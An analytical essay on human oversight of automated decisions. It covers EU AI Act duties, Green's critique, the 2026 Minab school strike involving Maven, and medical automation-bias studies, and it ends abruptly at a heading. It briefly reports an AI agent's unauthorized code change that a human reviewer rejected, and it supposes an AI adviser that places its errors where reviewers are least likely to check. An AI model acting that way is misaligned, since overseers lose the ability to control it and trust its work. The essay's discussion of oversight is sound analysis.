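The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the benefits office's own duties. The office must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months in most cases. To the extent that the office controls the input data, it must also ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A lawyer for the hotel worker could argue that an annual total is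 not relevant to whether she had income in January. But this duty is about what goes into the system, and the office may not control what the tax authority sends.

The office must also tell claimants that it is using the system. The hotel worker might respond by sending her payslips, which would provide outside evidence. However, Article 26 doesn't require the office to show her the estimate or wait for her reply.

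Apart from special rules on biometrics, none of the three articles requires evidence about an individual case beyond what the system selected. An office could follow all of them while its officers saw only the system's output and the data behind it. Data protection law may require more where it applies. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* describes July 2025 guidance on Article 22 of the GDPR, in which the Dutch authority expects human assessors to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. Under that standard, the officer would have a reason to look for the payslips.

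### Two people to confirm a face

Article 14(5) comes closer to requiring informational independence. It covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a security camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, distinguishes two ways to organise a check by two people. In a sequential check, one person decides and a colleague reviews the decision. In a parallel check, both assess the case without knowing each other's answer, so neither can influence the other. The requirement to verify "separately" fits a parallel check better.

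The two reviewers required by Article 14(5) can work separately and still make the same mistake, because both are checking a match the system chose. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in five. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would confirm only one false match in 25. But a system that searches a million faces returns the face that looks most like the person on camera, and a resemblance that fools one reviewer will often fool the other. The real figure could therefore be close to one in five. Article 14(5) does not specify what the reviewers must examine, but a train ticket placing the suspect in another city would be better evidence than a second look at the same two photographs.

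The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research showing that police in London overestimated the accuracy of a live facial recognition system, judging its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. It also describes how police in Detroit arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong.

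Under Article 26(10), police who search recorded footage for a face may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output, even where the two-person rule does not apply. They need evidence besides the match, but the article does not specify how strong it must be or where it must come from. A witness who picks out the suspect only after seeing the system's photograph adds very little to the match.

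### Green's two charges

Crick cites the 2022 journal version of Green's article, which reviews 41 policies. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise human discretion. The other seven, including the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, call for "meaningful" oversight.

Green's main criticism is that people can't do what these policies assume, and he cites evidence that they are bad at judging when to override an algorithm. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations may not help, since studies have found that they can make people trust an algorithm more even when it is wrong.

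This problem differs from the hotel worker's missing payslips. A judge has a court file and can question the defendant, so she doesn't depend on the risk score for her facts. If judges still make decisions worse by overriding it, independent information is not enough. But the evidence is mixed. A risk score predicts one outcome, while a judge must also weigh considerations the score leaves out, so departing from it isn't necessarily a mistake. That defence is much weaker for the racial disparities. Green also mentions an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff were able to override many of its errors.

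He also argues that these policies give false reassurance about flawed systems and shift blame from the people who chose them to the people who operate them. The Austrian employment service, for example, praised its algorithm for jobseekers as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it called the algorithm a mere "second opinion" for staff to review. After the wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the facial recognition system was wrong 96% of the time.

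In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green objects that a score that is never allowed to change a sentence is useless, because it can improve sentences only by changing some of them.

### Making the institution justify itself

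Green would require an agency that wants to use an algorithm to first explain in writing why it suits the decision, given how reliable the algorithm is and how much discretion the decision needs. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be banned however accurate the algorithm was. The agency would also have to show by experiment that people can oversee the algorithm and that decisions improve as a result. Developers could begin by testing members of the public in a laboratory and then test the officials who would use the system. The agency would publish its report and would need approval for it from an elected body or through a public consultation process. Green's model is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

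To run the experiment at the benefits office, researchers could give officers 100 flagged cases with known correct answers, including 20 innocent claimants. If the officers cleared the innocent claimants no more often than chance, the office would learn that its review added nothing. It could repeat the test with payslips in the files to find out whether missing information was the cause. None of the three articles requires a test like this. Article 13 requires information about the system's accuracy, but not about how well officers and the system perform together.

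Under the proposal, the councillors who review the report may themselves depend on the agency and the vendor for information. The experiment reduces this problem only if somebody independent designs it. Council approval also takes time, which may be justified for a fraud system that affects thousands of people but not for a minor tool.

The EDPS reaches similar conclusions from failures in practice. Poland's employment offices used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax data against the income that welfare recipients had reported, many employees sent debt notices without proper review because managers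 had set volume targets. Article 26 requires that overseers have authority and support, which would address some of this. The EDPS adds that overseers must intend to prevent harm, a condition the Act does not mention. It cites an experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones and tended to put their company's interests first.

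Kaczmarczyk (2026), in *Illusion of Control*, a Polish study of the AI Act and the GDPR, argues that the human in the loop often passively authorises the algorithm's decisions and has no real capacity to question them. She attributes this partly to informational asymmetry, and calls for a clearer standard of meaningful human control and stricter requirements for the human's role. Her study interprets the law and does not measure how often humans approve decisions passively. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, likewise finds that both laws neglect the quality of oversight.

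### What a human can add without catching errors

These criticisms assume that the human is there to correct the system. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers rarely say what they want the human to do, and list nine possible roles. Several of these roles would make sense even if the benefits officer never caught a wrong flag.

| Role | What the benefits officer would do | Does she need evidence of her own? |
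|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch wrong flags | Yes |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Enough to notice the failure |
| Justificatory | Give the claimant reasons | Yes, or she can only repeat the system's |
| Dignitary | Ensure that a person, not a machine, judges the claimant | Disputed |
| Accountability | Answer for the decision | Not to be answerable, but to deserve blame |
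| Stand-in | Show that the authorities have done something | No |
| Friction | Slow the process down | No |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job | No |
| Interface | Help the claimant deal with the system | No |

Friction is the clearest example. Crootof and colleagues recount how Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MIDAS accuse people of fraud and seize their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. An audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, and the state eventually reversed about 44,000 cases. Twenty officers each approving 20 accusations a day would have needed 110 working days to get through that many. Even if they had approved every one without reading it, the delay might have allowed complaints about the first few thousand to stop the rest.

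Michigan also offers some evidence that human review can correct errors. When a human reviewer was involved, 44% of the accusations were wrong. That rate is still terrible, and the staff may have reviewed different kinds of cases, so they may not account for the whole improvement. But the improvement suggests that even poor human review can be worth having.

Accountability is harder to separate from information. The hotel worker could question or sue a named officer who had no way to spot the mistake. But Crootof and colleagues consider it legitimate to hold an officer responsible if she had the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Otherwise the officer may be what M. C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame and so protects the system and the people who chose it.

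The list is therefore a better defence of human involvement in general than of Article 14. Under Article 14(2), human oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Friction can serve that purpose, but keeping jobs or giving the public someone to blame does not. Crootof and colleagues also criticised the Act's approach, using its 2021 draft as an "anti-example" of how to regulate these systems.

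### Timetable and guidance

These duties do not yet apply because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR, has postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include public benefits and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as some medical devices.

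Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has a guideline devoted to Article 14, so *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026) goes a little too far in saying that nobody has explained exactly how companies should carry out human oversight or how authorities will enforce it. But the standard is still under discussion. *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (DG Humana, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers jointly called for "meaningful human oversight" and for stronger safeguards where a system is high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse.

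The most practical guidance is the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for the EU's own institutions. It includes limits on each operator's workload, planted errors, periodic tests of operators without the system, and the power to halt the system without fear of reprisal. It also extends the idea behind the two-person rule beyond biometrics, recommending that more than one person independently review any decision with legal effects, such as withdrawing funds. A benefits office that adopted this would have two officers review the hotel worker's file, but both would see the same annual total unless one of them asked for her payslips.

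## Human approval of targets in the 2026 Iran air campaign

The EU's AI Act exempts military systems, but armed forces give similar assurances about human oversight. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began an air and missile campaign against Iran. US forces chose many of their targets with the Maven Smart System, software that Palantir makes for the Pentagon. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, based on Bloomberg's reporting, Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select targets independently and that human commanders decide on strikes. On the first day of the campaign, missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

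### From intelligence to a strike order

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes six stages in US targeting, following an account by Shashank Joshi of The Economist:

1. A commander asks for targeting options in a particular scenario.
2. An intelligence directorate uses satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources to build a database of thousands of possible targets. It also draws up "no-strike" lists of buildings such as schools.
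3. A "weaponeer" matches targets with available munitions.
4. A lawyer tells the commander what the consequences of various strikes would be.
5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff turn the plan into orders for the units that will carry it out.

Maven speeds up several of these stages. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) recounts how Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the software. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, and suggests which unit should attack a target and with what weapon. Commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems, but can now choose a target and a way to attack it by clicking on one screen. After a strike, Maven can process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

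Accounts differ on the role of Claude, the language model that Anthropic supplied for Maven. Klare writes that commanders can use Maven and Claude together to list targets and rank them by importance. Defense One reports that Claude does not recommend targets directly and mainly helps coordinate Maven's other parts, several of which are older than any language model. Anthropic may no longer supply the US military, after refusing to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

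Pentagon policy requires humans to select every target. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, the headquarters running the campaign, has said that AI lets his planners do hours or days of work in seconds. A commander may therefore still make the final decision even though software has done much of the preparatory work.

### Review time per target

Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate* reports more than 1,000 strikes in the first 24 hours. The White House later counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. If reviewers work around the clock, each checking one target at a time, the average time per target is the minutes available times the number of reviewers on duty, divided by the number of targets.

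| Pace | One reviewer on duty | Ten reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 1.4 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 340 targets in 24 hours | 4.2 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 1,000 targets, reviewed over 48 hours | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes |

The calculation treats each strike as one target and assumes that one person, with no other work, reviews it. The figure of ten reviewers is invented. If three of them had to approve each target, each reviewer would have a third as much time per target.

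Staff may have chosen many of the targets long before the hectic first day, so its pace does not prove that the reviews were hasty. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military leaders say that the compound in Minab had probably been on a list that the US has compiled over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. They also describe another human review in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they are right, the staff had years to check the school. Lack of time better explains mistakes about targets that Maven produced after the campaign began.

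### The school in Minab

The missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school at about 10:45 a.m. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to two US cruise missiles and counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Other counts are higher, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths.

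On 7 March, President Trump said without evidence that Iran had done it. The next day, the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, ProPublica reports. By 11 March, a preliminary US military investigation had found the United States responsible, according to officials who spoke to The New York Times. Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

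The school shares a block with a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which Just Security, a legal website, describes as a lawful target. The school building was part of the base until a fence separated them some time between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the targeting records, apparently missed the change. People involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that the records still listed the site as an IRGC facility, and that Maven recommended it, among other sites, for attack on the first day.

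The Pentagon had not published its findings by late October. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school site. On 20 October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the investigation was continuing, according to Hui (2026), a reporter for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Five days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that the final report was nearly complete and that officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections. According to Hui's summary of the Bloomberg story, investigators blame faulty intelligence, outdated satellite photographs and excessive reliance on AI.

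### What is known about the part AI played

| Claim | Who makes it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Maven helped choose targets in the campaign | Senior US officials, by name | Established |
| Outdated records listed the school as military | Preliminary investigation, as officials described it to reporters | Well supported |
| Maven recommended the site for the first day | Bloomberg's unnamed sources | Reported, not officially confirmed |
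| Some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much | Bloomberg's unnamed sources | Reported, not officially confirmed |
| Maven's speed outran the staff's ability to verify targets | Defense One | A critic's inference |

Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they called "human error in wartime". That explanation is compatible with most of the table. Analysts may have failed to update a record, Maven may have passed on the outdated record, and officers may then have approved the target without checking it. But the site was probably on the older list, so the United States might have attacked it even without Maven.

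The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. His assessment does not establish what the person who approved the strike could have known.

Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. Better image recognition would not have solved the problem with the school, however, because software that recognised every building perfectly could still have attached an old military label to it.

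### What the approving officer could have learned

A hypothetical officer deciding whether to approve the site in Minab has a file that shows a building labelled as an IRGC facility, next to other buildings that the IRGC really does use. Because the label fits the surroundings, reading the file more carefully would not necessarily make her doubt it. Asking the weaponeer or the lawyer may not help either if both work from the same record.

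The directorate that compiles the no-strike list also compiles the target database, so the list is not a separate safeguard. Analysts who believe that a school is a barracks will put it on the target list and leave it off the no-strike list. The officer might then take its absence from the no-strike list as confirmation that the building is military, even though both lists reflect the same mistake.

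If the file showed that nobody had checked the site since 2012, she could have asked for a new satellite photograph. That would have shown the fence, but perhaps not what the building was used for. To learn that it was a school, she would have needed a source such as a public map or someone who knew the town. The Decoder describes a proposal to compare targets automatically with services like Google Maps and send any mismatch to a human.

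The military also had specialists in preventing civilian harm, who could have given separate advice. Bloomberg reported that they did not assess the site before the strike, and it linked this to staff cuts and decisions about their role.

The Decoder also reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. If the officer could have opened that note, part of the failure was that she overlooked available evidence, which automation bias could help explain. But she could have been alert and still missed the note if it was in a database that her file did not draw on. Even with access to every database, she would have needed a reason to search for this one building among a thousand targets.

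### The duties to distinguish and verify

Under the law of war, attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects such as schools. Those who plan or decide on an attack must also do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. This duty goes beyond Article 14 of the AI Act, which mostly concerns what the overseer knows about the system.

What the duty requires depends on what is feasible. A soldier under fire may have seconds to decide, but the school had been outside the fence for about a decade. If comparing a target with a public map takes one minute, one analyst could check 13,000 targets in about 217 hours, or less than six hours a day over the 38 days. The map might be wrong, and an enemy could label a base as a school, so a mismatch would be a reason to investigate further before striking.

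Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of attacking a civilian object. Lawyers usually judge a commander by the information reasonably available to her at the time, so she might escape blame for a mistake she could not have detected. But the duty to verify also covers those who plan attacks, so an armed force cannot satisfy it by giving faulty information to the person who makes the final decision.

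### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, sets US policy on human control of weapons. Commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because no single level of judgment suits every situation.

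The directive applies only to weapons. Maven recommends targets for other equipment to attack, so on a plain reading the directive does not cover it. A missile that flies to a building an officer has chosen raises no problem under these definitions, however little she knew about the building. The directive also requires weapons to use data sources that the relevant staff can audit. A similar rule for Maven might have exposed an old record.

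The policy is under review. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported on 8 June that the president had told the military to adopt AI faster. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a presidential memorandum, apparently the order Weaver reported, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The deadline was around early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. Just Security also notes that AI in the Iran war already automates or advises on steps before anyone aims a weapon, which challenges rules that focus on the weapon itself.

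Congress may add a law requiring human judgment. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft's sections on autonomous weapons and military AI would require the department to ensure that personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. If the requirement covered systems like Maven, officials would have to decide how much an officer must know about a target before her approval counts as judgment.

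### Do decision-support systems raise the same problem as autonomous weapons?

In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (April 2026), Villar distinguishes control, which includes the ability to intervene in time, from judgment, which means applying the law of war to the circumstances of a particular attack. An officer who can approve or reject every target has control in this sense, but may be unable to exercise judgment.

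People decide in advance which kinds of targets an autonomous weapon may lawfully attack, and the machine applies those decisions to situations nobody foresaw. When a military uses a decision-support system instead, a human is present for each attack, but the software has already selected the features it treats as relevant and turned them into a target for approval. Villar argues that this leaves the officer without the context she needs to decide whether the target is lawful. Calling this a human decision makes the system look more legitimate than it is. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini have similarly proposed extending the concept of meaningful human control to decision-support systems.

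Villar accepts software that only displays information and leaves people to work out which objects are lawful targets, but she objects to software that generates the targets. The distinction is reasonable when a system infers from phone records that someone is a fighter, because the officer may be unable to reconstruct the inference. It would have helped less in Minab, because a program that only displayed the Defense Intelligence Agency's record would have shown the officer the same false label. The officer lacked evidence from outside that record, and a human analyst could have left her equally dependent on it.

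Villar also goes too far in saying that these systems prevent officers from understanding the context. Whether they do depends on what other information an officer can open, whom she can ask and how long she has to decide. But Villar's main point holds, since approval alone does not show that anyone has judged whether a target is lawful.

### Commanders have always relied on their staff

One reply is that no commander has ever personally verified every target. A commander relies on analysts, who rely on photographs and informants she may know little about. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, her staff have always had much of the real authority. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, places Minab alongside two earlier US strikes in Afghanistan, one that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and one that killed ten civilians, including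 seven children, in 2021.

This history shows that removing AI would not give commanders reliable information, but their earlier dependence may still have been harmful, and software may change it. An analyst who spends an afternoon on a target list may notice a playground, and a commander can ask her why she believes a building is a barracks. If software produces the list in minutes, perhaps nobody will look at the building long enough to notice anything.

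At a fixed error rate, a faster campaign also makes mistakes more often. Suppose one target record in 1,000 wrongly labels a school or clinic as military, and nobody catches these mistakes. A force attacking 20 targets a day would hit such a building about once every 50 days, while one attacking 340 a day would do so about every three days. Both would make the same number of mistakes if they attacked the same list, but the slower force would have weeks after the first mistake to find its cause. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI amplifies and entrenches existing failures and that we should not treat it as a separate source of error.

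### Control before the last step

A second reply is that people can exercise control long before anyone approves a target. This is consistent with tracking and tracing, the two conditions for meaningful human control, and with Wood's comparison with a thermostat. Designers can limit what a system does, testers can find where it fails, and commanders can set rules of engagement, which specify when their forces may attack.

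Directive 3000.09 relies heavily on such measures. It requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, and weapons must keep to the time and area their commanders intended. If they can't, they must stop or get more input from an operator. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. A substantial change to the algorithms or intended targets triggers a new review.

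Similar controls on target selection could have protected the school even if the approving officer knew nothing about it. For example, a rule could bar attacks on any fixed site unless someone had checked it against a recent photograph and a public map within the past year. Maven could enforce the rule by leaving unchecked sites off its lists. This might protect civilians better than relying on a tired officer to question a thousand targets a day.

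But the people who write the rules need information too. Testing only Maven's software might have missed the problem, because the software could have reproduced the faulty record exactly, so somebody would have had to test the records as well. If inspectors checked 500 at random and found five serious mistakes, commanders could expect about 130 among 13,000 targets from the same database, and could refuse to use it until analysts had updated it. Inspectors who compared the records only with other military databases might miss mistakes those databases shared.

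Early controls also can't cover everything that might change before an attack. A building that was empty when checked last month may now shelter displaced families, so somebody still needs the power to stop an attack when new information arrives.

The military's reported response to Minab combines both kinds of control. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software, which can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military also added more open-source information and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. These changes could have caught the mistake about the school. But Maven still can't correct the military's official databases. And if the officer sees the new outside evidence only through Maven, she still depends on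 Maven to show her when its recommendation is wrong.

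## Doctors who can examine the raw data themselves

The officer who approved the strike on the school in Minab may have seen only a faulty label. Doctors who use AI can usually look at the scan or listen to the heart themselves, as well as read the AI's conclusion. Medicine is therefore a good field for testing what difference access to the raw data makes.

European guidance quoted by the ICO already says that a human review of an automated decision should include a "thorough assessment of all the relevant data". Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) adds that reviewers also need information the AI did not consider, since otherwise they tend to rely on its output. In recruitment, for example, the AI might count an applicant's years of experience while a manager assesses skills that the application form can't capture. A reviewer who inspects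 only the data the AI used can find out that the AI misread a record, but not that the record itself is misleading, as the hotel worker's annual total was. The medical experiments mostly test access to the data the AI used.

### A failing AI and forty heart sounds

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians to listen to 40 recorded heart sounds and classify each as normal or abnormal. An AI also classified every recording. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its answers so that its accuracy fell from about 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and zero on the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as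 a further clue that the system had broken down.

Half the participants saw the AI's verdict before they listened. The other half listened and recorded their own verdict first, then saw the AI's and could revise their answer. Psychologists call this second procedure cognitive forcing, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend something similar for people who supervise AI agents.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, when the AI was always wrong and participants could be right only by rejecting its verdict. In that last block, participants who saw the AI's verdict first were right 65% of the time, compared with 52%, or about chance, for those who formed their own view first. Cognitive forcing therefore brought no benefit.

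That group's first answers, given before they saw the AI's verdict, did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks. Participants had the same sounds and mismatched traces for their first and final answers, so the mismatch alone probably doesn't explain why their final answers were worse. They gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI, since their confidence in their own verdicts fell faster than their trust in the system.

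On a yes-or-no question, an AI that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, as long as the user knows which it is. But few of the 48 users noticed that the AI had become less reliable. Only six mentioned it afterwards without prompting, and only 18 did when the researchers asked about changes.

The hollowness objection doesn't apply to these doctors, because they had evidence the AI could not hide. They still showed automation bias despite having access to the raw data.

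The experiment has several limitations. Eighteen of the participants were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the results. Participants could not examine a patient or consult a medical history. The AI always declined in the same order, so the order may have affected the scores. A real system is also unlikely to go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases. A slower decline might be harder to notice, but doctors on a ward would have more evidence to help them notice it.

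Radiologists have shown the same bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

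### An accurate AI in breast screening

In real screening, radiologists have done better with AI than without it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI decided whether one radiologist or two would read it, and also helped them detect suspicious areas. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with the AI, compared with 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with the AI.

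This success does not rule out automation bias. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten experienced readers from Britain's National Health Service examine 60 mammograms without AI, then examine them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. The readers' median detection rate for those cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

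Suppose the AI marks 90 of every 100 cancers and misses the other ten. Suppose also that radiologists find 74% of the marked cancers on their own and 85% with the AI's help, and that Taib's figures hold for the missed ones. The table shows how many cancers they would find in total, and how many they would find if the AI missed 30 instead.

| Cancers the AI misses, per 100 | Found without AI | Found with AI |
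|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73.7 | 80.4 |
| 30 | 73.1 | 71.2 |

The radiologists behave the same way in both rows. Following the AI helps them if it misses fewer than about 26 cancers in 100 and harms them if it misses more. Apart from Taib's two percentages, the numbers are invented, and real radiologists might become more careful with a worse system. But the heart-sound experiment suggests that many would not notice it was worse. The Swedish AI was accurate and the heart-sound AI was failing, which is enough to explain why one helped and the other did harm.

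The Swedish result also doesn't show that radiologists corrected the AI, because a team can find more cancers by following a good system. In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, the AI was right 90% of the time and physicians using it were right 81% of the time, so the human's final say made the diagnoses less accurate than the AI's alone.

Neither AI erred strategically. Schlicker and colleagues chose the errors to simulate a malfunction, and the screening system had no goal that missing a cancer would advance. An adviser like the prosecutor could concentrate its errors where readers are least likely to check, and neither study tested whether access to the raw data protects against that.

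### When experts override correctly

Some experts recover from bad advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical-care physicians written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and asked them to choose a combination of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure for each case. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible choice. The AI's recommendations in these difficult cases were often poor, although across 6,928 past patients it had done better than the doctors who treated them.

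| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who received a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself, though not significantly better than physicians without AI. They chose the recommended treatment in 27% of cases, compared with 8% for unaided physicians, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor, so they did accept some bad advice. But when the advice was poor, they also often chose a neighbouring treatment, such as the same drug with a little more fluid, and these choices were much more likely to be optimal than more distant ones. Physicians in the heart-sound experiment could only answer "normal" or "abnormal", so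 they had no intermediate option, and they had much less information about each patient. Either difference may explain why the sepsis physicians coped better.

Reviewers who inspect the work directly can also stop an AI that acts against their interests. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how a human code reviewer rejected an AI agent's unauthorized change.

Whether an override is likely to be right depends on who is usually right when the human and the AI disagree. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images and then saw an AI's diagnosis. When they rejected the AI's answer, their final diagnosis was right only 32% of the time, compared with 96% when they switched to it. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, the humans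 were usually right. Seven radiologists looked for fractures in children with brittle bones, and in 86 instances at least five of them disagreed with the AI. They were right in 76 of these. Five trained readers who all see a fracture are probably right, and they are less likely to be mistaken than a single reader who disagrees with the AI.

A high override rate does not prove that oversight is good. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of these overrides rejected correct advice. Adding explanations and separate advice for each type of data raised acceptance of correct advice from 68% to 77%. Rejection of wrong advice fell from 44% to 35%, a difference too small for the experiment to distinguish from chance. The extra detail made people more willing to agree with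 the AI, which improved their decisions because the AI was usually right.

Not every mistake that doctors share with an AI comes from automation bias, because some cases mislead both. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw the AI's suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 57% of the consultations where it erred. But physicians who never saw the suggestion made the same error 40% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant.

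Physicians may also have the evidence they need and still fail to learn from it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, showed 105 physicians 60 imaginary patients, each labelled by an AI as highly or weakly sensitive to a drug. The physicians decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels meant nothing. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating of its effectiveness was 50 out of 100. The physicians rated it 51 for the "weakly sensitive" patients and almost 70 for the "highly sensitive" ones.

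The label had influenced which evidence they collected. They gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients, so on average they saw only about three of those 30 go untreated and had very little evidence of how many would have recovered anyway. In a second experiment with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still rated its effectiveness at 68 for one group and 47 for the other, when the correct answer was 0. Vinas and colleagues caution that the disease was fictitious and that doctors have good reason to follow established classifications when they know nothing else.

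### Attention as a budget

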